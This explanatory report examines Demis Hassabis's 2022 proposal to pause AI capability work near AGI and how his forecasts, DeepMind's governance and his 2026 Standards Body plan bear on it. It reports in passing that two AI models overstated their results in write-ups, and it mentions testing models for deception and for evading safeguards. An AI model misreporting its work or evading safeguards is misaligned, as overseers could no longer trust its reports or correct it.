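# Demis Hassabis's 2022 proposal to pause AI development near AGI and gather leading scientists

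## What Hassabis said in 2022

Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, made the whole proposal in one answer during a podcast interview in March 2022. He said that as AI systems approached human-level generality, it might be best to stop making them more capable for a time, study them in minute detail, and bring in the world's best scientific minds to help. He gave the mathematician Terence Tao as an example and called the idea "Avengers assembled", after the comic-book heroes who band together against threats too large for any one of them.

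Hassabis had been a chess prodigy, a video game designer and a neuroscientist before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Google bought the company in 2014 for about $500 million, according to Time's *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution* (2023). In 2022, DeepMind was a subsidiary of Google's parent, Alphabet. Its best-known systems were AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, and AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In the July 2022 Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Demis Hassabis*, he described the company's mission as solving intelligence and then using it "to solve everything else".

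The first step is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by which Hassabis means an AI system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. He told Fridman that a system could be tested for this on thousands, perhaps eventually millions, of tasks that together cover the whole range of human thinking. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was not general in this sense, since it could not even play tic-tac-toe. When it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, Hassabis, then a student, was more impressed by Kasparov, who could ride a bike, speak several languages and do politics with the same brain that played chess. By this standard nobody had built an AGI in 2022, and Hassabis did not think anyone was close.

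### The exchange with Hannah Fry

DeepMind released *The promise of AI with Demis Hassabis* (Google DeepMind, 2022) on 15 March 2022 as the last episode of its podcast's second season. The episode is a half-hour interview by the mathematician and broadcaster Hannah Fry. The question about a pause came a little past halfway, and the conversation leading up to it affects how one reads Hassabis's answer.

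Hassabis had already told Fry that AGI might arrive within "the next decade or two". He expected progress to be gradual until some threshold, with a "middle zone" beforehand in which the systems would start to feel "interesting and strange", and he named a few kinds of behaviour he would watch for. After he described the future he hoped for, with cures for diseases such as Alzheimer's and a new source of renewable energy, Fry asked what kept him awake at night. He said one of his biggest worries was what people would do with AI on the way to AGI, and that he did not think society was ready for it yet.

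Hassabis thought AGI could be 20 years off and that society had not come to grips with it, so Fry asked him whether DeepMind had "a responsibility to hit pause at any point."

Hassabis answered "Potentially," then described what he had always imagined. His answer combined four parts that are easier to judge separately.

Hassabis said the time to act would come "as we got closer to the sort of gray zone", meaning the period shortly before AGI. He credited that phrase to Fry, and his own term for the same period was "middle zone". In his answer, he did not recommend stopping in 2022. A few minutes earlier, he had told Fry that the systems of the day were "just kind of programs that execute, albeit they learn", so by his own account that time had not yet come.

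Hassabis proposed pausing "the pushing of the performance of these systems", meaning work to make them more capable. This is narrower than a halt to AI research. He did not suggest switching off existing systems or withdrawing them from users, and he wanted one kind of research to speed up, since the purpose of the pause was study.

In the third part of the proposal, researchers would use the time to analyse the systems "down to minute detail" and "maybe even prove things mathematically" about them, so as to learn the limits of what they were building. The "maybe even" suggests that Hassabis knew proof would be harder than analysis. Someone who tests a system learns how it behaved on the inputs they tried. A formal proof is a mathematical argument, often one that a computer can check, that a system has some exactly stated property, for instance that no input can make it issue a certain command.

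Hassabis did not tell Fry why he would leave this work until so late, but a remark he made to Fridman four months later offers a likely reason. He called AI "an engineering science" because researchers have to build what they study before they can take it apart to see how it works, whereas physicists and biologists study things that already exist in nature. On that view, nobody can study near-AGI systems in detail until somebody has built them. This does not rule out useful work before then, and Hassabis did not claim that it did.

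The last part of the proposal was to gather leading scientists. At that point, Hassabis said, "all the world's greatest minds should probably be thinking about this problem". He singled out "the Terence Tao's of this world, the best mathematicians", which fits the hope for proofs. He said he had already raised the matter with Tao, a Fields Medal winner. As he acted out the pitch for Fry, Tao might be working on the Riemann hypothesis (an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, still unproved in 2022), and that might be the best thing in mathematics, "but actually this is more pressing". Hassabis did not tell Fry how Tao had replied.

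Hassabis's description of who would take part varied a little. He spoke first of all great minds, then of mathematicians, and then of an "Avengers assembled" of "the scientific world". Earlier in the same interview, he had said that DeepMind would need philosophers, sociologists and psychologists to work out what values to give an AI system and what a word like "happiness" should mean in its goals, but he did not mention them when he discussed the pause. He later recast the gathering as a "CERN for AI", an international project to carry out the last steps to AGI jointly.

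### Advice, intention and prediction

Hassabis committed himself to less than the superhero image suggests. Most of his answer was hedged advice: a pause "might be" the best thing to do, and the great minds should "probably" be working on the problem. Fry had asked about DeepMind's responsibility, but after "Potentially" he talked more generally about the best thing to do and what "you" could then analyse, and he never said that DeepMind would stop.

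Hassabis went further when he said that this was "what I would be advocating". This was a modest promise to argue for this course once the gray zone came, without a commitment to halt anything. People can fairly ask later whether he kept it.

Hassabis's answer is weak as a prediction. He introduced the idea with "I always imagine" and by the end called the gathering "a bit of like my dream", which suggests he didn't expect it to happen. He didn't claim that rival companies would also stop, or that Tao and others would leave their own work if he called. He had some reason to avoid such claims. On Fridman's podcast, he described the world as more fragmented than ever and cited climate change as a problem on which we "can't seem to get our act together globally".

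Hassabis was mostly giving advice and barely made a forecast, so a failure to pause when AI companies reach the gray zone near AGI would not prove a forecast of his false. It would be fairer to judge him on whether the advice was good and whether he gave it once companies reached that point.

### What he left open

Hassabis did not say who would pause. Fry had asked only about DeepMind, but the answer could apply equally to one company, a few leading ones or everyone. A company that paused alone would give up its lead and might change little else, while a worldwide pause would need governments.

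Hassabis also did not say how long the pause would last. If its purpose is to learn the limits of the systems, it would presumably last until researchers had learned them, which could take months or decades. He did not say whether a thorough analysis would be enough to end the pause or whether a proof would be required, or whether an alarming finding would make the pause permanent.

An outsider in 2022 also could not have known whether Hassabis was able to order even the simplest version of a pause, in which DeepMind stopped by itself. DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, chaired its internal ethics board, the Institutional Review Committee. She told Time that disagreements on the committee went to DeepMind's executive leaders for a final decision. It was less clear what would happen if those leaders disagreed with Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company. Ibrahim said only that "we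 haven't had that issue yet", and Time noted that neither company had made public what legal power DeepMind had to resist Alphabet.

### Other interviews of the time

Hassabis gave several long interviews in the year after the podcast, which help show how settled the idea was. In the ones discussed here, he asked for caution, mostly about releasing AI systems, whereas the pause he described to Fry was on building more capable ones.

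Hassabis came closest to this proposal in his conversation with Fridman. Fridman brought up a Google engineer who believed that one of the company's language models was sentient, and asked whether AI systems should always remain tools. Hassabis replied that language models were not ready for deployment at scale, because "we don't understand them well enough yet". Researchers first needed better ways to analyse them and better guard rails, and he was "very confident" that these would come. He wanted controlled scientific testing rather than live experiments on the public, because a powerful technology can do a lot of harm before anyone can fix it. He also wanted advice from well outside computer science, from philosophy, the social sciences and even theology. DeepMind had already done this on a small scale, consulting about 30 bioethicists and other experts before it released AlphaFold.

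Here, as in the podcast answer, Hassabis wanted to understand the system before going further and to ask outsiders for help. But he was talking about delaying the deployment of 2022's language models. In his answers on deployment, sentience and the dangers of power, he did not propose to stop raising performance near AGI or call for mathematicians to drop their work.

The Time profile appeared on 12 January 2023, some weeks after OpenAI's ChatGPT became a sensation. In it, Hassabis appeals for caution in general but doesn't propose a pause or a gathering of scientists. "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," he said, playing on an old Facebook motto, and he urged competitors to take more care than before. He complained that some people in the field were like experimentalists who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material". The reporter summarized this as "calls for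 the AI race to slow down", which describes a slower pace rather than a pause.

According to the same profile, DeepMind published its Chinchilla research in early 2022, around the time of the podcast. The research explained how developers could get more capability from the same amount of computing power. Hassabis said that the internal ethics board had discussed whether publishing it would be unethical, since less scrupulous firms could use the result. DeepMind went ahead, partly because "we weren't the only people to know". Publishing it was consistent with what he told Fry, as he did not think the gray zone had begun. But the decision shows how the existence of competitors could settle such a question inside the company, and there would presumably still be competitors in the gray zone.

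Hassabis made a similar point about release in March 2023. In Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023), he said developers should be "bold and responsible" and should use the scientific method to understand their systems before releasing them.

### How the remark became known

DeepMind did not advertise the remark. Google DeepMind's website describes the episode as a conversation about why AGI is possible, what problems it might solve, the role of consciousness, and a meeting Hassabis once had with Stephen Hawking, but does not mention the pause. The only trace of it in the show notes is a further-reading link to Wikipedia's article on the Riemann hypothesis. The audience was small for a company as well known as DeepMind. A third-party listing for the YouTube version of DeepMind's *The promise of AI with Demis Hassabis* showed 30,451 views by October 2025,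 on a channel with 663,000 subscribers, though this excludes people who listened in podcast apps.

Hassabis's remarks reached a more interested audience through LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and the risks of AI. In the spring of 2022 a user there, William Kiely, posted *DeepMind: The Podcast - Excerpts on AGI*, which contained passages he had transcribed from two episodes of the season for people who did not want to listen to them in full. He kept the hesitations, including an "uh" just before "Avengers assembled", which is useful because much of the meaning depends on how Hassabis hedged.

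Kiely also added a heading that presents the passage as a plan for AI safety and a call to "pause AI development". Hassabis had spoken of pausing the push for performance, and he did not use the words "AI safety" in that answer. Readers who see only the heading will think the proposal was broader and firmer than it was. The post drew a dozen comments, and some commenters raised weak points, such as whether Hassabis meant a global pause or one at DeepMind alone.

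The press seems not to have noticed the proposal in 2022. Even Time's long profile of Hassabis ten months later, which focused on his warnings, did not mention that he had talked of pausing AI development.

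## The condition: signs that AGI is close

Hassabis proposed a pause only for the period shortly before AGI, so anyone following his advice needs to know when that period has begun.

The signs he gave Fry of this "interesting and strange" period, as Kiely transcribed them in *DeepMind*, were "a truly original idea", the creation of something new, a scientific theory "that ends up holding", and a problem that the AI comes up with by itself and "wants to solve". He ran these together in one sentence, and they make most sense as three signs rather than four, with the theory as an example of an original idea.

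Hassabis called the signposts "a few things I look out for", hedged with "perhaps" and "maybe", and did not say how many would have to appear. He had just said that no existing system felt sentient or aware to him, so he may have meant the signposts partly as signs of a mind.

Creating something new is too easy a sign to meet if taken literally. AlphaGo played moves in 2016 that surprised professional Go players, yet Hassabis still thought in 2022 that no system had reached the middle zone. The signs worth testing are therefore whether a system has an original idea and whether it chooses its own problem.

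### Four mathematical results of 2026

Most of the relevant evidence comes from mathematics, where experts can tell whether a result is correct and sometimes know how people and AI systems divided the work.

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs of points in a plane that lie exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the argument, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this was the first time a language model had resolved even a "somewhat famous" problem.

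On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that, under the standard equations of fluid flow, speeds can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out a human idea very quickly, which is impressive but isn't what Hassabis said he would look for.

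The Unique Games Conjecture concerns problems for which nobody knows a fast exact method, such as finding the best way to split a network in two, so computer scientists settle for approximate answers. The conjecture implies that, for many of these problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is as hard as finding exact answers. On 6 October, OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture by an AI, including a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, described the construction in the proof as completely new.

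This proof was one of hundreds of results that OpenAI released together. Williams counts 706, while the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, counts 722 manuscripts. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine, which put the number at 377 and reported that most came from a single prompt. People gave the AI very little guidance on most of these problems.

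On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the problem Hassabis had imagined calling Tao away from. The hypothesis states that all the important points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero lie on one line. If true, this would tell mathematicians how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, without an ordinary paper. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code within a day, several independent checkers accepted the proof, and two comparison tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis.

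*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length the announcement in which Alpöge describes who did what. Mathematicians already knew how to prove a simpler analogue of the hypothesis, and one of those proofs depends on how many times over a function vanishes at a point. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this. Alpöge worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to combine two ideas that fitted together in a simplified setting, and steered the work to the right setting for the real problem. "Then Claude began to leave me in awe," Alpöge wrote.

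Alpöge gave one of tens of examples. To imitate the missing ingredient, they tried a chain of transformations called theta lifts. Claude suggested using √X steps for a sum over the numbers up to X, so a thousand steps for the numbers up to a million. Alpöge expected that suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that current AI could not have produced this proof on its own, and that it needed months of guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician who also knew AI well. He seems right about this proof, but given the October results, his argument generalizes poorly to AI in mathematics.

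### How far the signposts have appeared

AI has probably reached the signpost of producing a truly original idea, at least in mathematics. In a March 2026 interview that Williams quotes, Tao said mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge supplied some of the starting ideas for one proof, which makes it weaker evidence of an AI's originality. The Unique Games proof may be better evidence, because a specialist found its construction completely new.

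A scientific theory that holds up is harder to find. In the same ten days of November as the Riemann proof, AI systems helped produce a candidate framework for combining gravity with quantum theory and a proposed new definition of the Standard Model, physicists' account of the known particles. Both appear in VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). A computer can check a proof in a day, but physicists may need years to find out whether a theory is true. Hassabis asked for a theory that "ends up holding", and it is too early to tell whether either of these will.

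An AI did not choose its own problem in any of the four mathematical results. People posed all four, the oldest in 1859. Claude made important choices within the Riemann proof, but Alpöge had set the goal. VentureBeat likewise concludes that human researchers still set the agenda. Hassabis appears to agree. 图灵人工智能's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026), a Chinese report of an interview with him, reports that in June he thought AI's next hurdle was to start posing questions rather than to answer harder ones.

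Evidence also suggests that AI systems are much less inventive outside mathematics. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI reported on a test of whether two models could invent a method for training AI. Human researchers had recently found a good method that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the human method.

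This was one task, and the two models that failed were not the strongest (Alpöge used an unreleased one). Still, a new training method is close to what Hassabis described, since it is an original idea that has to hold up in experiments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of AI safety, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to carry over to anything people can definitely test, including AI research. Epoch AI's result counts against that, but only weakly, because it came from other models. Williams leaves open whether the ability to solve such problems extends far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding.

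At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis called the systems of the day "nowhere near" AGI and thought that "one or two more breakthroughs" might be necessary, according to *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026). The gaps he named were learning from just a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, and reasoning and planning. He also said that AI would have to develop breakthrough conjectures of its own, which he considered "much harder" than tackling existing ones. The four results do not fill that last gap, because each settled a question that people had already asked.

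Hassabis has since made this demand more concrete with what he calls the Einstein test. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, describes it as training an AI only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. 程 (2026), in the Chinese article *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, describes a version in which the AI's knowledge stops at 1901 and it has to come up with what Einstein published in 1905.

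Either version changes the significance of a new theory produced by an AI. In 2022 Hassabis would have taken one as a sign on the way to AGI, but in 2026 he treats one as a test of whether AGI has arrived, though it would have to be a very great theory. The pause was supposed to come before AGI, so waiting until an AI passed the Einstein test would mean pausing too late.

### The forecasts

Hassabis's own forecasts are the other way to tell whether AGI is close. In March 2022 he expected it in the "next decade or two", meaning 2032 to 2042. His forecasts moved much closer during 2026. In May he told Axios that he was increasingly confident the industry had found the right technical path (*DeepMind CEO*). 澎湃新闻's Chinese report *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) describes the change from "three to five years" to "two to three years" between April and October.

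| When he spoke | Forecast for AGI | Years this implies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | "the next decade or two" | 2032 to 2042 | *DeepMind* |
| January 2026 | five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 | Kahn |
| April 2026 | very likely within five years | by 2031 | 澎湃新闻 |
| May 2026 | around 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029 or 2030 | Axios |
| June 2026 | three to five years, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 | 澎湃新闻 |
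| October 2026 | two to three years | 2028 or 2029 | Kanchwala |

Hassabis made two further statements without giving a number. In a July 2026 essay, he put AGI "a few short years" away. In August, he told his staff that he felt it was "close at hand", in a note that Google published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, by Pichai and Hassabis.

Hassabis's forecast for AGI has clearly moved closer. Between January and October, the early end of his range moved by more than two years, from the start of 2031 to late 2028. The late end of his October range falls before the earliest date in his 2022 forecast. The change was probably less smooth than it looks in the table, since Hassabis was speaking loosely to different audiences and Kanchwala notes that outlets disagree about his earlier figures.

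Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and is its chief AGI scientist, has changed his mind much less. In early 2022 he gave AGI about a 50% chance by "2030-ish", and said he had always felt that way. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 and expected full AGI within a decade. Legg uses "minimal AGI" to mean a system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Full AGI would also match the most exceptional human minds.

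Hassabis said at Davos that AGI must include the highest levels of human creativity, so his standard is closer to Legg's full AGI. Although both men mention 2028, Hassabis is now the more aggressive forecaster, because he expects AGI by this harder standard at about the time when Legg gives even odds of meeting an easier one.

### Whether the warning comes early enough

In 2022 a commenter on Kiely's LessWrong post asked how sure Hassabis was that the signposts would appear early enough before AGI to leave time for a pause and the mathematical proofs he hoped for. The commenter also asked why the work should not start earlier if it was so important. Another commenter worried that Hassabis was counting on "a clear fire alarm".

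The signposts came before AGI as Hassabis defines it, though not by every definition. If his October forecast is right, there will be roughly two and a half to three and a half years of warning, counting from the unit distance result in May 2026. That is enough time for a pause, but nobody knows whether it is enough for the research the pause is meant to allow.

After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, announced that the AGI era had begun, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed that AGI had arrived. By their standard, the warning lasted about four months, from May to September, and the commenter was right. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026) reports that Legg rejected their claims in September. He did not think Astra met even OpenAI's own definition of AGI, a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive work. Hassabis's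 definition is the fair one for judging his own proposal, but a pause that involved OpenAI would require OpenAI to accept that AGI had not yet arrived.

The worry about a fire alarm has held up better. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone at a dinner the evening before Alpöge's announcement asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years off. Aaronson advised against being sure about that, since AI had already proved a weaker version. Most forecasters were less careful. Mowshowitz reports that the forecast on the site Metaculus was still 2035 just before the announcement and had been in the 2040s as recently as July, and Williams notes that Tao had recently speculated about 2050. If people can be this wrong about a single, exactly stated problem, they could easily misjudge when something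 as vague as AGI will arrive.

People also disagreed about what the proof meant. Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared the proof to a company announcing a stock of partly enriched uranium. Marcus thought the need for a human guide showed that AGI had not arrived. These views are compatible, since a warning sign should come before what it warns of, but they suggest very different degrees of urgency.

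This is a good reason to start the research early, as the commenter suggested. Some of it may have to wait for systems closer to AGI, but the rest can begin before everyone agrees that AGI is close.

### Whether the condition is met

By Hassabis's 2022 criteria, the gray zone has probably begun. AI has produced what look like truly original ideas in mathematics. It hasn't yet produced a scientific theory that has clearly held up, and in the best-documented cases it hasn't chosen its own problem. Hassabis presented these signposts as examples of what he would look for on the way to AGI, so it would be odd to require all of them before acting, though on that strict reading the condition is not met. His forecasts also suggest that the gray zone has begun, because a period two or three years before AGI is hard to call anything but close.

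Hassabis himself has told his staff that AGI was close at hand, and in May 2026 he said that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity". The singularity is a hypothetical point beyond which AI changes the world too fast for people to foresee what follows. He told Axios that he had chosen such provocative terms partly to make governments and economists prepare more urgently. But he did not say in any of these statements that his signposts had appeared or that the gray zone had begun. In October he still named the ability to offer original ideas as something that would set AGI apart from today's models, according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026).

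## The pause: who would stop, and whether anyone has

Hassabis left open whether he meant a worldwide pause or one at DeepMind alone. A LessWrong commenter asked what the plan would be for a worldwide pause, which would require rivals to trust one another. DeepMind would need Google's consent to pause alone.

### Why stopping alone is costly

Suppose two AI labs, A and B, are equally close to AGI, and each can either pause or keep building. The numbers below are invented and represent how good each lab thinks the outcome would be for itself.

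| | B pauses | B keeps building |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A keeps building** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by building, whether B pauses (4 rather than 3) or builds (1 rather than 0). B faces the same choice, so both build and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

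Promises alone don't solve this, because each lab gains by breaking its promise. Verification can, if the other lab can react in time. Suppose each lab would catch the other cheating with probability *p* and then resume building, leaving both with 1. A lab that cheats can expect *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 4, or 4 − 3*p*, while a lab that keeps the agreement gets 3, so cheating is the worse choice once *p* is above one third.

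A bigger prize requires better inspection. If building alone were worth 10 instead of 4, a cheat could expect 10 − 9*p*, and *p* would have to be above seven ninths, or about 78%, to deter cheating. This matters for Hassabis's proposal because he wanted to pause shortly before AGI, when a lead would probably be worth most. But a lab that thought near-AGI systems endangered everyone, including itself, might value building alone at less than 3. It would then have no reason to cheat and would only need to be sure that the others had stopped.

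### Whether DeepMind could stop by itself

The LessWrong commenter who had worried about a fire alarm also doubted that Hassabis had the power to pause DeepMind. Press reports had given the commenter the impression that the company's safety committee was a rubber stamp, which Google would ignore once serious money was at stake.

Events since then mostly support the commenter. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group. Hassabis ran the combined unit, and in *Announcing Google DeepMind* he told staff that a new scientific board under Koray Kavukcuoglu would oversee the direction of its research. He later told the journalist Sebastian Mallaby that DeepMind's negotiations with Google over its governance were a matter of growing up, and that "you have to move from idealist to realist", hopefully while keeping your values. William Kiely quotes the passage from Mallaby's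 book *The Infinity Machine* in *williamkiely's shortform*.

On 5 August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, including developing Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. He reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, and did not take Hassabis's former title (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026).

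In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers said that the lab was losing some of its independence. One of them said that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting to California and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. But Hassabis's note to staff, which he and Pichai published along with Pichai's, partly supports the engineers' account. Hassabis wrote that Gemini had been in the hands of Kavukcuoglu and other leaders "for a while".

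Pichai's note makes a pause look unlikely. He told the same staff, "We have to accelerate all this work", while giving Hassabis a role that let him focus fully on shaping the future of AGI. Since August, a pause at DeepMind has depended on Kavukcuoglu and Pichai. Hassabis can still argue for one, and has more time to do so, which is all he promised to do in 2022.

### What Hassabis has said about pausing since 2022

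The first public test of his position came in March 2023, when an open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. "I didn't sign because a six-month moratorium doesn't help," Hassabis told Mallaby, in another passage that williamkiely posted. He said that only the signatories would have stopped, whereas a useful pause would have to include every country, including China, and somebody would have to monitor it.

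He also thought a pause could make things worse. Chips and data centres would keep improving during a long moratorium, so when it ended, a gifted programmer in a garage might have the computing power of a data centre. In 2023, at least, only a few companies led the race, and their heads knew each other.

The point about monitoring is the same problem as in the payoff table. The point about chips also counts against the pause Hassabis had described to Fry, because chips would improve during that pause too. They would improve less during a short pause, but he had not said how long his would last. Two months after the letter, he did sign a one-sentence statement, which did not call for a halt but said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

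In September 2025 the activist Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside DeepMind's London office. He wanted Hassabis to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies did the same.

At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis almost the same question. If all the other big AI companies were willing to pause the development of bigger models so that regulation and society could catch up, would he advocate it? "I think so," he said. He added that it had always been his dream that people would "maybe collaborate" scientifically as AGI came close, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes Robert Wright's newsletter. This is recognisably his 2022 proposal, but Chang's question assumed the hardest part, which is getting everyone else to agree.

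At another Davos session, Hassabis said that "a slightly slower pace" than he was predicting might be good, but that it would require some coordination. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, told Amodei that he could just slow down, he replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He preferred to stop selling advanced chips to China. That would leave "competition between me and Demis", which he was confident the two of them could work out. Stopping sales would remove the need for an agreement with China only if it could not get or make enough chips elsewhere.

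Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* also describes the executives as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, and notes their bad timing. At the same meeting, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney warned that the institutions countries use to solve problems together were under threat. Hassabis saw shortages of memory chips and a retreat from open research slowing AI without any agreement, and told Semafor, for *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast".

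### The Standards Body

Hassabis proposed a mechanism for coordination in his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026. The month before, the US government had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models with an export-control order, and the company had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for the Axios article *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

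Hassabis's Standards Body would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. AI companies would provide most of the body's funding. He told Axios that he wanted a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

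Under the scheme, the Standards Body would choose a set of benchmarks and update them regularly. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer had released it openly. Weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. The Standards Body would encourage developers of frontier models to publish technical details, protect their systems against theft, vet key staff and fund enough safety research.

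These developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. The companies would help write the early tests. Later the Standards Body would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the process had proved effective, a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the US.

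Hassabis raises something like a pause only after this. If the situation became serious enough, the Standards Body's role could grow to include "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* describes this as a potential mandated pause, which goes further than Hassabis did. He did not specify what finding would trigger a slowdown, who would order it or how anyone would check that the companies had complied. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a LessWrong commentary, describes the proposal as good but short on details.

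Most of the scheme therefore controls release, while the 2022 proposal was about development. A company could pass every test on time and still train its next model as fast as it liked. The scheme also misses dangerous models that a company never releases. In *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) raises the related gap that a government could build a powerful model for its own military and never need access to the American market.

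#### Support and criticism

Hassabis's rivals received the essay unusually well. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk both called it "thoughtful". Kahn reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman endorsed it. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. Even David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump who generally opposed regulating technology, saw merit in the idea. Amodei wanted something stronger, a federal agency with the power to block unsafe models. Still, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that this was the first time the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all put similar prescriptions in writing.

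Critics pointed to FINRA's record. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it. FINRA can also label high-risk firms "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year, although the consultancy SLCG counted at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted independent audits and a precise plan for making the tests compulsory. The technology analyst Carmi Levy called the proposal self-serving.

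A common worry about such bodies is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says nobody in the world knows what happens next* argues that Hassabis avoids this charge by exempting models below the frontier. The exemption protects small competitors from rules that suit large ones, but it doesn't address the kind of capture that critics found at FINRA, where the regulator may go easy on the firms that fund it. An independent majority on the board would help, depending on who appoints it.

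#### What the government did

Hassabis had briefed the Trump administration before he published, and hoped the Standards Body would be operating "before year-end". Within a week, according to Kahn, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan for a similar organisation under the Securities and Exchange Commission, the agency that supervises FINRA.

On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. These measures overlap with what Hassabis and Bengio wanted but do not amount to the Standards Body. Each company hires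 its own auditor, whereas Hassabis wanted a common organisation to test every frontier model. The measures also do not give anyone the power to coordinate a slowdown.

### Who has stopped or slowed down

By December 2026 there had been many statements about slowing down and several delayed releases, but nothing close to the pause Hassabis described. The table sorts the year's main events by what was held back.

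| 2026 | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
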